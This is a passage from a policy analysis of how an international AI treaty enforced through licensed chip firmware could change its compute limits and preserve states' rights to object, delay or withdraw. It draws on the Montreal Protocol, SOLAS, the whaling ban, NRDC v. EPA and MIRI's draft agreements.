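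The precedents conflict on how to add new forbidden uses. The Montreal Protocol requires an amendment to control a new substance, while SOLAS has gained new chapters by tacit acceptance, including the one on port security. Governments wanted that chapter urgently and broadly agreed on it. The Net-Zero Framework would also have been a new chapter, but it met strong resistance. A ban on a new category of AI work could easily divide governments in the same way, so it should need explicit acceptance. If all the parties support a ban, they can still accept it quickly.

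Changing who signs updates changes who will control every later decision. SOLAS keeps its amendment procedure in its articles, where tacit acceptance does not apply, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol amended the treaty to change their voting rule in 1990. A chip treaty should exempt routine cases from this stricter process. If a government replaces a stolen key, the same government still signs, so a technical body could handle the exchange like a security patch.

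### A range for the compute limit

With a range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, such as the one described earlier for firmware, a majority could lower the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 but no further. Keeping the limit as strict as it was at the start would require that full reduction within about 15 months if progress were sixfold a year, or 25 months if it were threefold. After that, each further cut would need the parties' explicit acceptance.

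A wider range would last longer but make the advance consent less meaningful. To offset five years of sixfold annual progress, the parties would have to be able to lower the limit to about 1.3 × 10^21. On joining, a state would have to accept that a majority could cut the longest permitted run on the cluster of ten thousand chips described earlier from almost twelve days to about two minutes. If algorithms then improved more slowly than expected, that majority could still lower the limit that far and stop most AI training.

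The treaty could restrict how fast the limit changes as well as how far. If a majority could cut the limit by at most a factor of six each year, it could lower 10^25 to about 1.7 × 10^24 in the first year and reach 10^24 early in the second. A would have time to prepare, and the parties would keep pace with expected progress. They would still need an emergency procedure for a sudden advance.

An AI treaty could also tie the range to measured progress. Argentina and other states made a similar proposal at the IMO in 2026, under which fuel targets would change according to how much low-carbon fuel ships were using. Under an AI treaty, an expert panel could estimate each year how much training efficiency had improved, and both ends of the range would then fall by that factor. This would separate cuts that preserve the original bargain from those that make it stricter.

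The panel's estimate would then become the most important number in the treaty. If the panel reported sixfold progress two years in a row, a limit of 10^25 would fall to 2.8 × 10^23. If it reported threefold progress, the limit would fall only to 1.1 × 10^24, four times as high. Developers keep many of their best methods secret, so the panel might have to rely on companies with a stake in the result. Combining the panel's estimate with a cap on how much the limit can change each year seems the most promising version, because it would reduce the harm from a mistake.

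Governments may be reluctant to agree on future numbers. In the November talks at IMO, opponents of the framework wanted to remove its fixed value for 2040, and the outline agreed a week later leaves the targets open. Delegates discussed reviewing the targets every five years. A compute limit reviewed only every five years would be useless within a year or two, so AI negotiators could not put off agreeing on new numbers for that long.

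### Why permitted uses do not fit in a range

A chip applies a compute limit by counting operations and comparing the total with the limit. To apply a permitted-use rule, it has to identify what the operations are for. Such a rule might let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. In reinforcement learning, however, a model first produces many answers, and the developer then uses the scored answers to change the model. At the chip level, producing the answers looks almost the same as serving customers. A data centre approved only for running models could produce the answers and send them to another site, where the developer would change the model.

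The parties could set a numerical limit in such a rule, for instance by letting a data centre use up to 1% of its operations for small changes to existing models. At that limit, the cluster of ten thousand chips could use 10^24 FLOP for such changes in about 116 days. But a chip can enforce the limit only if it can identify which operations count as changing a model. If the parties later broadened the definition of changing a model to include producing answers for training, the rule would become much stricter even though the percentage stayed the same.

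A range also requires an order from strict to permissive. Any limit between 10^24 and 10^26 is stricter than the upper end and looser than the lower one. But a rule that forbids training on genetic data is neither stricter nor looser than one that forbids training models to write software. A government that accepted both rules would not thereby have agreed to ban training models for weather forecasting.

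A list of approved programs would be easier to enforce, because a chip can check a program's hash. A majority could add programs to the list, while removing one might require a larger majority. But companies revise their software constantly, and even a small correction changes the hash. The parties could not vote on every new version, so a technical body would have to approve most of them. That body could delay approval for one country's companies while approving their competitors' programs, without any change to the treaty.

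The draft framework for shipping had a similar weakness. According to LISCR, it left the use of the fund's money, and who would decide on it, to guidelines that governments would write later. A state asked to accept a permitted-use rule would have even more reason to want the rule's details first, because they would determine what its own data centres could run. The treaty should therefore require states to explicitly accept the category and its definition, and let the technical body decide only whether a particular program fits that definition.

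## Can a state be bound at home without a new act of consent?

When a parliament approves a treaty that includes a quick amendment procedure, it usually doesn't vote on the later amendments. An amendment can bind the state without binding its companies, because in many countries companies have to follow a new treaty rule only once a national body has written it into national law. But a signed chip update could restrict what a company's computers can do before any national body has acted.

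### Is advance consent really consent?

The usual defence of quick procedures is that states agreed to them when they joined. A government that ratified the Montreal Protocol knew from article 2(9) that other parties might later outvote it. Scott's *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* similarly finds that new procedures across environmental treaties stretch the traditional rules without departing significantly from the principle of consent.

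This defence works only if the treaty clearly grants the power. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, discusses the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, whose parties may take the decisions "necessary to promote its effective implementation". She agrees with the legal scholar Gruszczynski that such general wording, unlike article 2(9), does not let a conference impose binding rules. An AI treaty that merely required a council to keep the compute limit under review would probably not let the council impose binding changes either.

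A conference can also extend an obligation by interpreting it. A European protocol on air pollution required states to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% by 1993. The treaty's governing body later decided that states also had to keep emissions at or below that level after 1993. According to Fitzmaurice, this kind of interpretation seriously affected which states counted as violators, although no state had ratified it. The council of an AI treaty could similarly decide that a "training run" includes all later training of the same model.

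Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not ratified or otherwise affirmatively accepted that particular rule. This covers Montreal adjustments and SOLAS amendments that bind a state because its government did not object. He argues that joining a treaty does not amount to consenting to whatever its procedures produce. He cites the jurist Christian Tomuschat, who calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction" because a state that accepts a voting procedure has not accepted the content of every future vote.

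Helfer does not oppose such rules. He quotes Jutta Brunnée, a scholar of environmental law, who considers the conventional process too slow to respond to environmental decline. In his best example of speed, the UN Security Council made the core provisions of the convention against the financing of terrorism binding on all 191 UN members less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only four states had ratified the convention by then.

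Helfer warns that states are more likely to disobey rules they did not accept. He expects less disobedience where each state gains by complying as long as the others do, and more where each gains by leaving the effort to others, as with many environmental problems. A compute limit looks more like the second case. Helfer did not consider rules enforced by hardware, but his argument suggests that if chips made a rule hard to disobey after the vote, states would have more reason to refuse to join, or to demand a veto first.

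*Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) makes the strongest case against requiring consent. It argues that if every state can refuse a change, only changes that benefit every affected state can pass, so existing rules survive even when most states would be better off without them. Guzman also doubts that consent does much to improve compliance. Developing countries, for example, consented to the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property because membership required it, and compliance has been a major issue ever since.

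But his remedy is milder than a Montreal vote. He wants states to give more weight to soft law, meaning norms that come from international organisations and tribunals but are not fully binding. Chips that enforce a limit cannot give a norm partial weight, because they either run a computation or block it. Chips that only attest could support soft law by showing that a company had exceeded a recommended limit, and governments could then decide how to respond.

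*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) describes a growing view that an order based on consent is out of date when countries depend on each other so much. Krisch worries that the alternatives reduce the control of all but the most powerful states. *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, by Benvenisti and Downs, replies that consent never hindered powerful states much and was often a formality for weaker ones. It quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compares the consent of most states to clicking "I Agree" when upgrading a computer's operating system, because staying out or leaving would do them too much harm. A small state whose data centres would stop working without the next ruleset would be in almost the same position as that computer user.

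Benvenisti and Downs put more hope in procedures that make powerful states listen to objections and give reasons for their policies. Helfer notes that ratification also lets national institutions review a rule, though he sets aside the democratic objections. An American court considered some of those objections in 2006.

### *NRDC v. EPA*

The case concerned the exemptions for methyl bromide described earlier. The United States had asked to keep using about 10,000 tonnes of the pesticide in 2005, for 16 purposes. In March 2004, the Montreal parties allowed it 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could be new production and imports. The rest had to come from existing stocks. Under the parties' decisions, a country should first take every feasible step to reduce its use, and should permit new production only if its stocks were insufficient.

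The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that permitted all 7,659 tonnes and also let buyers without an exemption use the stocks. The agency did not reveal how large the stocks were, but the evidence suggested that they were at least as large as the country's whole allowance for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA should have subtracted the stocks from new production, reserved them for critical uses and checked whether the country needed 8,942 tonnes. If the stocks were that large, subtracting them might have left little or no room for new production.

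The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit first had to decide whether NRDC could sue. It had earlier dismissed the case because the risk to the group's members seemed trivial. On rehearing, it accepted estimates that the rule would give between one person in 129,000 and one in 200,000 a nonfatal skin cancer over a lifetime. That meant two to four cases among NRDC's nearly half a million members, which was enough to let the group sue.

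NRDC still lost, and Judge Randolph (2006) wrote for the court in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that applies the protocol in the United States. The protocol recorded only that the parties would agree on exemptions later, without suggesting that their decisions would bind national courts, and courts do not usually enforce an agreement to agree. The decisions also did not clarify an unclear term in the treaty, because the treaty gave no details about the exemption. The other parties had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States, which suggested that they saw the conditions as a matter for negotiation.

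The court also had constitutional concerns. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given an international body lawmaking power or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. Randolph imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, after which the countries' representatives agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He thought nobody would say this had changed American law. The court interpreted the statute so that it did not have to decide whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional.

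Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was "precise and limited" and did not decide whether judgments of international tribunals bind American courts. A week after the ruling, the international law blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006) questioned whether decisions of international organisations are only political commitments. EPA continued to grant exemptions, allowing 9.48 million pounds (about 4,300 tonnes) of new production and imports for 2007, although NRDC's *Bush Admin. Refuses to Stop Production or "Black Market" in Methyl Bromide* (2006) claimed that the industry's stocks could meet all legitimate needs.

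The ruling does not cover adjustments, since both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The case for treating adjustments as part of American law is much stronger, because Congress had defined the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". But the court's constitutional concern seems to apply to them as well, since a meeting of mostly foreign governments can change what the American statute refers to. A defender could answer that Congress knowingly accepted this for a narrow group of chemicals.

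### From the treaty to national law

In practice, American companies follow the EPA rules that implement the Montreal parties' adjustments, not the adjustments themselves. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to speed up its own schedule when the protocol's becomes faster, but EPA must first publish a proposal and invite comments. A company can challenge the final rule in court.

Congress can also interrupt this process. In 1997, the parties set a 2005 deadline for phasing out methyl bromide. Congress then told EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and not to be stricter. If the parties later chose an earlier date, the United States would be obliged to the other parties to meet it, but this provision would give EPA no power to impose it on American companies.

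The United States treats tacitly accepted shipping rules in a similar way. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a change to MARPOL's main text needs the Senate's approval. For most changes to the annexes, the Secretary of State consults the Coast Guard and then decides whether to object. The executive branch can therefore accept these changes by not objecting, without a Senate vote. Federal agencies then write any rules needed to apply the change to shipowners.

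The United Kingdom has a more direct method. Since 2015, its Merchant Shipping Act has let ministers make regulations that refer to an international instrument "as amended from time to time". Once such a regulation is in place, a later IMO amendment can bind British shipowners without any new British rule. This is the closest legal equivalent to a direct chip update, but it depends on a power that Parliament granted and can withdraw.

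The EU's Court of Justice has been more willing than the American court to apply decisions of treaty bodies. In *Sevince* (1990), it held that people could rely in national courts on decisions by a council set up under an agreement with Turkey, if the wording was clear and unconditional. But those decisions gave rights to Turkish workers, and a court may be more careful when a foreign decision takes rights away.

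The court was more careful in *Kadi* (2008). The Security Council had put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of supporting terrorism, and an EU regulation froze his assets. The court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the evidence. It could not annul the Security Council's decision, but annulling the regulation was enough to protect him because European banks had frozen his money under it. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

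### When the update comes before the law

No court or scholar seems to have considered a treaty rule enforced on companies through their own hardware, so the consequences have to be inferred from older cases. In the earlier example, an update needs signatures from any four of the five parties, P, Q, R, S and T. Suppose P, Q, R and S lower the compute limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP over T's objection, while a company in T is planning a run of 5 × 10^24. When the company's licence runs out, the next one requires the new version, and its chips can no longer do the run. The company has broken no law in T, and no official there has made a decision about it. Unlike Kadi, it has no domestic regulation to challenge.

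The missing national step would have given the company time to prepare, a chance to comment and a court in which to challenge the rule. It would also have let T apply the rule loosely. In the methyl bromide case, the conditions on stocks lost most of their force in EPA's rule. NRDC would presumably have welcomed a mechanism that made those conditions impossible to ignore. A government that wants its rivals' companies to obey a limit has the same reason to prefer direct updates, though those companies have good reason to fear them.

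A lawsuit over a direct update would run into several problems. In an American federal court, the company would have to show that it was injured, that the defendant caused the injury and that the court could remedy it. The injury would be obvious, but an order against T's government would achieve nothing if T had never signed. Suing a government that did sign would probably not help either. Even if a court in S declared S's signature unlawful, the chips would still accept it, and restoring the old limit would take a new update with four signatures. The international secretariat would also be hard to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts.

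A court would therefore have to act before the government signs. In the United States, a company might have a strong case at that stage. The 2006 ruling recognised the executive's power to make international agreements that "constrain its own behavior" within the limits of statutes and treaties. An update to the chip rules would also constrain private companies, so an official who signed one without authority from Congress would have a weak legal basis for doing so.

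A national signature could restore much of the safeguard. Chips in T would accept an update only if T had signed it as well, and T's law could forbid the regulator to sign until it had published the text, considered comments and made a rule that companies could challenge. This need not slow the update, since a quick national procedure could fit into the six months before a Montreal-style adjustment takes effect. But a lawsuit could delay the signature for another year, while better algorithms weakened the old limit. And if T never signed, its chips would keep the old limit, even if the treaty obliged T to sign.

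T could instead have its own regulator issue the licences that keep chips running. Refusing to renew a licence for the old version would then be an ordinary administrative decision, which a court in T could overturn. The company would have to sue before installing the new version, because its chips could not return to the old one afterwards. If licences also needed an international signature, the company could win its case and still be unable to do the run on its chips.

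| Arrangement | Decision the company could challenge in T | Could a court in T keep the old limit on the company's chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Any four of the five signatures are enough | None, if T did not sign | No |
| Chips in T also need T's signature | T's decision to sign | Yes, before T signs |
| T's regulator alone issues licences | Refusal to license the old version | Yes, until the company installs the update |
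| Licences also need an international signature | Refusal by T's regulator | No |

If an international official can immediately lower the limit for thirty days in an emergency, as in the MIRI drafts, a company could only seek a remedy afterwards. The treaty could set up a fund to compensate companies for mistaken restrictions, or an independent panel to hear their complaints. The Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people on its terrorism list. A panel for chip rules would need more than advisory power, because someone would still have to sign a corrected update. The parties could give the panel a key that can only restore the previous limit.

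A national parliament could also authorise direct updates when it approves the treaty, much as British law allows for shipping amendments. If it approved a fixed range for the compute limit, as described earlier, Tomuschat's objection would be much weaker, because the parliament would have accepted the possible results as well as the procedure. The objection would still apply to an open-ended power to add forbidden uses. In the United States, even a narrow range might raise the constitutional question that the court avoided in 2006, and a company whose chips had stopped a training run would have a strong reason to bring that question to court.

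## What remains of the right to opt out when chips enforce the rule

A state can have a clear legal right to refuse a lower compute limit and still be unable to exercise that right. Under an ordinary treaty, a government that refuses a change carries on as before. If its chips need regular licences, it must get a newly signed licence every few months to do so, possibly from a state that wants the refusal to fail.

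### Objecting, differing, delaying and leaving

A state may object to a single change, as under SOLAS, or openly apply a different rule, as under the Chicago Convention. It may also ask for more time or leave the treaty. Each of these four rights places different requirements on the chips.

An objection works only if the old ruleset stays valid on the objector's chips. Suppose version 7 of the ruleset sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP, version 8 lowers it to 10^24, and state A objects. State A then needs licences that accept version 7 for as long as its objection lasts. The treaty must either oblige the issuer to keep renewing those licences or give state A a key to renew them itself.

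Security patches make opting out harder. If version 9 fixes a security flaw but also contains the lower limit, A would have to choose between keeping a known flaw and accepting a limit it has refused. Rollback protection would stop A from installing version 9 and then returning to version 7. The signers could prepare a second version 9 with the fix and the old limit, but they would have to do this for every patch and every set of objections. Keeping the limit in a separate file from the rest of the firmware would avoid most of this work.

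To apply a different rule openly, A needs an exception that works only on its own chips. A licence can name a single chip, so the issuer could write the exception into the licences of all chips registered in A. Foreign companies would have a reason to move their chips there, and the treaty would have to specify whether the exception covers those chips. A stricter national rule is much easier to allow, because a chip can apply both limits and the lower one takes effect.

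The right to delay an update is the easiest to preserve. The licence permits the old version until a fixed date, and nobody has to act when the exemption ends. The chip only needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

Withdrawal is the hardest opt-out to preserve, because a departing state's chips still contain the ruleset and need licences from a body the state has left. To keep using them freely, the state would need a release, a signed file that removes the restrictions. If the state could sign a release alone, it could remove the restrictions in secret. The ruleset could keep the restrictions in force for twelve months after an owner loads the release, but the state might load it on the day it joined, as a precaution. A registry would probably have to countersign and publish each release.

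### Whaling under objection

Whaling offers a long record of what happens when important states opt out. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 Antarctic season. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains that a member can exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the zero limits. According to the Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2019), the limits became binding on all other members on 3 February 1983, and Peru withdrew its objection that July.

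At first the ban had little effect on the states that did most of the whaling. The entries for 1986 in the International Whaling Commission's catch table, including the Antarctic season that began that year, add up to 6,727 whales. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union killed 6,176 of them, or 92%, under their objections to the ban.

The Soviet Union last caught whales under its objection to the commercial whaling ban in the 1986/87 season. Japan withdrew its objection in three steps between May 1987 and April 1988, according to the International Whaling Commission. Norway killed no whales under its objection from 1988 to 1992, although the ban had never bound it.

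Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and had killed 15,375 minke whales under its objection by the end of 2022. The International Whaling Commission repeatedly asked it to stop. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the commission expressed concern that Norway had raised its quota despite three earlier resolutions. Norway's catch under objection rose from 218 whales in 1995 to 625 in 1998.

Norway needed a further objection because the commission had classified north-east Atlantic minke whales as a protected stock, and a separate rule forbids commercial hunting of such stocks. An objector to a compute limit could have the same problem if another rule, such as a limit on how many chips may work together, blocked the same training run.

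Japan and Iceland found other ways to continue whaling. Japan began whaling under scientific permits in 1987 and left the commission in 2019. Its recorded catch fell from 640 whales under permits for 2018 to 307 as a non-member in 2020. Iceland, which had not objected to the ban in 1982, left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

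The opt-outs weakened the ban but did not defeat it. In 2022 Norway and Iceland killed 729 whales under an objection or a reservation, less than an eighth of the number killed under objection in 1986. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against commercial whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, including those killed under scientific permits, but it credits the ban with preventing the extinction of several species. In another publication, the agency puts the number killed in the 1960s at about 703,000, or roughly 70,000 a year.

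Russia inherited the Soviet objection and still held it at the end of 2018, more than 30 years after its last use. Russia did not have to renew it, because an objection stands until the state withdraws it. If the ban had been a chip ruleset with 90-day licences, someone would have had to renew the old version about 145 times to preserve Russia's position.

### Endangered species and health regulations

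The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) lets a party enter a reservation when the parties add a species to its lists. The other parties then treat that state as a non-party for trade in the species. Norway has such a reservation for whales. The Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, reports that Norwegian whalers exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products under it in 15 years.

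The reservation did not defeat the trade ban, because parties without a reservation must still refuse commercial imports. Norway can therefore sell only to the few states that have also opted out or never joined. A compute limit lacks this safeguard, because A could use a forbidden model at home without needing a buyer.

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, treat a state's silence on an amendment as acceptance, as SOLAS does. In June 2024, governments adopted amendments that included a new alert level, the pandemic emergency. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It had already announced that it would leave the organisation, but said the amendments would still have become binding on it if it had not rejected them. They entered into force that September for the states that had not rejected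 them.

It is too early to say how much the American rejection has weakened the amendments. The older regulations already required states to report serious outbreaks, so the rejection did not remove that duty. Unlike with whaling, an outbreak that one state handles badly can spread to states that followed every rule. Dangerous AI could similarly harm states that had accepted a stricter limit.

### Exempting a small fleet and exempting 45% of the chips

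The whaling ban could survive Norway's objection because the harm depends largely on how many whales people kill, and a healthy population can replace a limited number. The rules that the International Whaling Commission suspended with the ban allow catches of up to 90% of a healthy stock's maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch the stock can replace year after year.

A compute limit may have no such margin. Suppose the 60 parties own ten million chips like those in the earlier cluster. One of the 58 smaller states would have about 50,000 and could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a little over two days. If one model trained at that scale could cause a catastrophe, exempting even this small state from the new limit would be dangerous.

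Exempting A would still be much worse. In 90 days, the small state could complete about 40 runs of 10^25 FLOP, while A could complete about 3,500. A could use its runs to compare many training methods, then run far more copies of the best model than the small state could. Other states could also watch the small state's few data centres closely and stop selling it chips if they saw something alarming.

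The two exemptions would also affect other states differently. B can probably ignore an exemption for a small state, but an exemption for A would allow B's main rival to use ten times as much computation per training run, giving B a strong reason to object too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an agreement can recover from a violation if the violator has not gained too large an advantage. They are discussing cheating, but a lawful exemption for 45% of the capacity could create the same kind of advantage.

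A large exemption need not be permanent. Countries that objected to the whaling ban at one point took 92% of the catch, yet the ban recovered, largely because the Soviet Union and Japan stopped whaling under their objections. But State A would have little reason to give up an exemption that kept it ahead of State B, and other states could hardly force it to unless it depended on imported chips.

A treaty could allow objections only while the objectors together held less than a fixed share of capacity, such as 5%. Nine of the smaller states could then object, but A could not. The exemption would still help states with unusual legal or economic problems. It would not satisfy A, and even nine small exemptions might be too many if a single training run was dangerous enough.

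### Updates that owners may decline

The simplest way to preserve the right to object is to let rulesets remain valid indefinitely, so that owners can decline any update. Aarne and Petrie point out that this would in effect create a ratchet, in which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would install an update only if it let them do something new.

The main drawback is weaker security. If the first version fails to block something it should, the parties cannot force anyone to install the fix. An owner already exploiting the flaw would be the least likely to install it. The parties also could not add new enforcement tools later, such as a way to restrict one owner's chips. And they could not start with a weak limit and tighten it later, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did.

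Some pressure to update would remain. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with a later version could be set to share advanced models only with chips that can prove they have it too. This resembles a port refusing ship certificates issued by an objecting state. The restriction would matter to a state that relies on foreign models, but much less to A, which can train its own.

A ratchet makes more sense if the first ruleset is very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine introducing such chips in data centres that only run approved models, while almost all existing chips are unrestricted. Research could move to the new chips later, after a general pause, as the parties allowed more kinds of work.

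In that case, opting out would no longer endanger other states, because a state that declined an update would keep the stricter rule. But opting out would also do little for a cautious state, because its rivals could still install the looser limit and train the models it was worried about.

### A baseline that no update can remove

A baseline ruleset, which applies when a chip's normal ruleset expires, would preserve a smaller amount of freedom. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If the baseline always allows sufficiently small computations, nobody can use updates to suppress small AI models everywhere. A generous baseline might also remove the need for a procedure to extend the old ruleset during a deadlock, since letting it expire would do less damage. States might accept majority voting more readily if they could fall back on the baseline after losing a vote.

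A chip could apply such a baseline by checking that it belongs to a small cluster with only a slow connection to other computers. The baseline could also allow finished models and common scientific simulations that the parties had permanently approved, so that hospitals and banks could keep using those models during a dispute. But if researchers discovered years later that one of the models was dangerous, nobody could revoke its approval.

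Owners might also try to build a large training run out of many small ones. Petrie and Aarne propose making chips wait before they continue from results whose origin they cannot trace. In their example, each run can use up to 10^26 FLOP and the wait is three months, so reaching 10^27 in successive runs would take at least 30 months. With the same wait and a limit of 10^22 FLOP per run, reaching 10^24 would take about 25 years.

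Petrie and Aarne consider it difficult to set a baseline at the right level. If it allowed too much, the parties could no longer control dangerous work, and if it allowed too little, it would be hardly better than none. Any baseline would also become more permissive in practice as algorithms improved, and the parties could not lower it.

The parties would have the same difficulty with security flaws, because they could repair a flaw in the baseline only if the chips' owners cooperated. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside. An attacker could deliberately let a chip's licence expire to return it to the flawed version.

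Major states might not accept a baseline as a substitute for a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect them to refuse an arrangement that could keep them out of research on the most advanced AI indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also think a baseline would be very hard to build into the first versions of the hardware, although engineers might add one later.

### Leaving under the MIRI drafts

Both of MIRI's draft agreements let a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must give twelve months' notice, the same as under the Outer Space Treaty and about four times what the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The drafts differ from those treaties in what the state must do during the notice period.

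*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the US-China draft, requires a withdrawing country to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. The country must hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The annotated treaty from If Anyone Builds It has almost the same clause and puts the cost of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

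Members that allow monitoring may keep much larger clusters, so a state that leaves ends up with less computing power than one that stays. It also remains subject to what the drafts call protective actions. If credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence, other states may sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them.

MIRI's team acknowledges that these duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses it found in earlier treaties. It worries that one state might leave to race towards superintelligence and that others would follow. It is also thinking of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

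This reasoning is consistent for a limit meant to prevent human extinction, but it leaves little of the right to withdraw. A government that left because it considered the limit too strict would gain nothing. Many governments would notice this before joining, so a clause that made it impossible to leave with working data centres could keep out the states whose membership mattered most.

The notes on the US-China draft mention ways to make leaving harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. New chips could also require licences from several parties, which would stop approving them if a state withdrew. Licensing would disable a departing state's chips without anyone entering its territory. But the same parties could withhold licences from a member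 that had lawfully objected to a change, or in a dispute unrelated to AI.

A milder arrangement would let each state commit its chips for a fixed period, such as a year, with renewal due three months before the end. If a state failed to renew, the others would have three months' warning before the restrictions on its chips ended. This would preserve a usable right to leave, but it would also allow A to train models of any size once its commitment ended, which MIRI's clause is meant to prevent.

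### State A under each procedure

In the last version of the 60-party example, only A opposes lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. The table shows which limit A's chips apply under each way of deciding. Where licences expire, a joint office outside A's control issues them for 90 days at a time and is supposed to follow the treaty. In the last column, chips without a valid licence fall back to a baseline of 10^22 FLOP per run instead of stopping. The entries for the technical body are for the case where the council has confirmed the emergency change.

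| Way of deciding | A may decline updates | Licences expire | Licences expire, with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding majority vote (Montreal Protocol) | 10^25, in breach of the treaty | 10^24, or the chips stop | 10^24, or the baseline |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | 10^25, lawful if A objected in time | 10^25 while the office renews the old version | 10^25 while the office renews, then the baseline |
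| Notified difference (ICAO) | 10^25, lawful if A gave notice | 10^25 while the office honours the notice | 10^25 while the office honours it, then the baseline |
| Signature of every approver, including A | 10^25, because the update fails | 10^25 if enough approvers extend it, or all chips stop | 10^25 if enough approvers extend it, or the baseline for everyone |
| Technical body, then council (annotated treaty) | 10^25, in breach of the treaty | 10^24, or the chips stop | 10^24, or the baseline |

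If a state can decline updates, it can keep its chips at the old limit whichever procedure the treaty uses to adopt a new one. The procedure determines only whether declining breaks the treaty. If it does, the other states must respond as they would to any other violation. A binding majority vote would give them a legal complaint against the state but no control over its chips.

If licences expire, A can keep the old limit under the SOLAS and ICAO procedures only if the office keeps renewing its licences. If the other 59 parties control the office, they can defeat a lawful objection by letting A's licences expire. The treaty could protect A by giving it a key that renews licences only for the version it has lawfully kept, and only on its own chips. A would then have the same freedom as an objector under SOLAS, and 45% of the computing capacity would remain outside the new limit.

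With a baseline, states lose less by refusing a new ruleset, especially smaller states. A country that mostly runs finished models could refuse and lose very little, provided the baseline allowed those models. Country A would lose its ability to train advanced AI, so it would probably accept 10^24 or refuse to join a treaty that could put it in this position. The baseline would therefore mainly help states whose refusal has little effect on the others.
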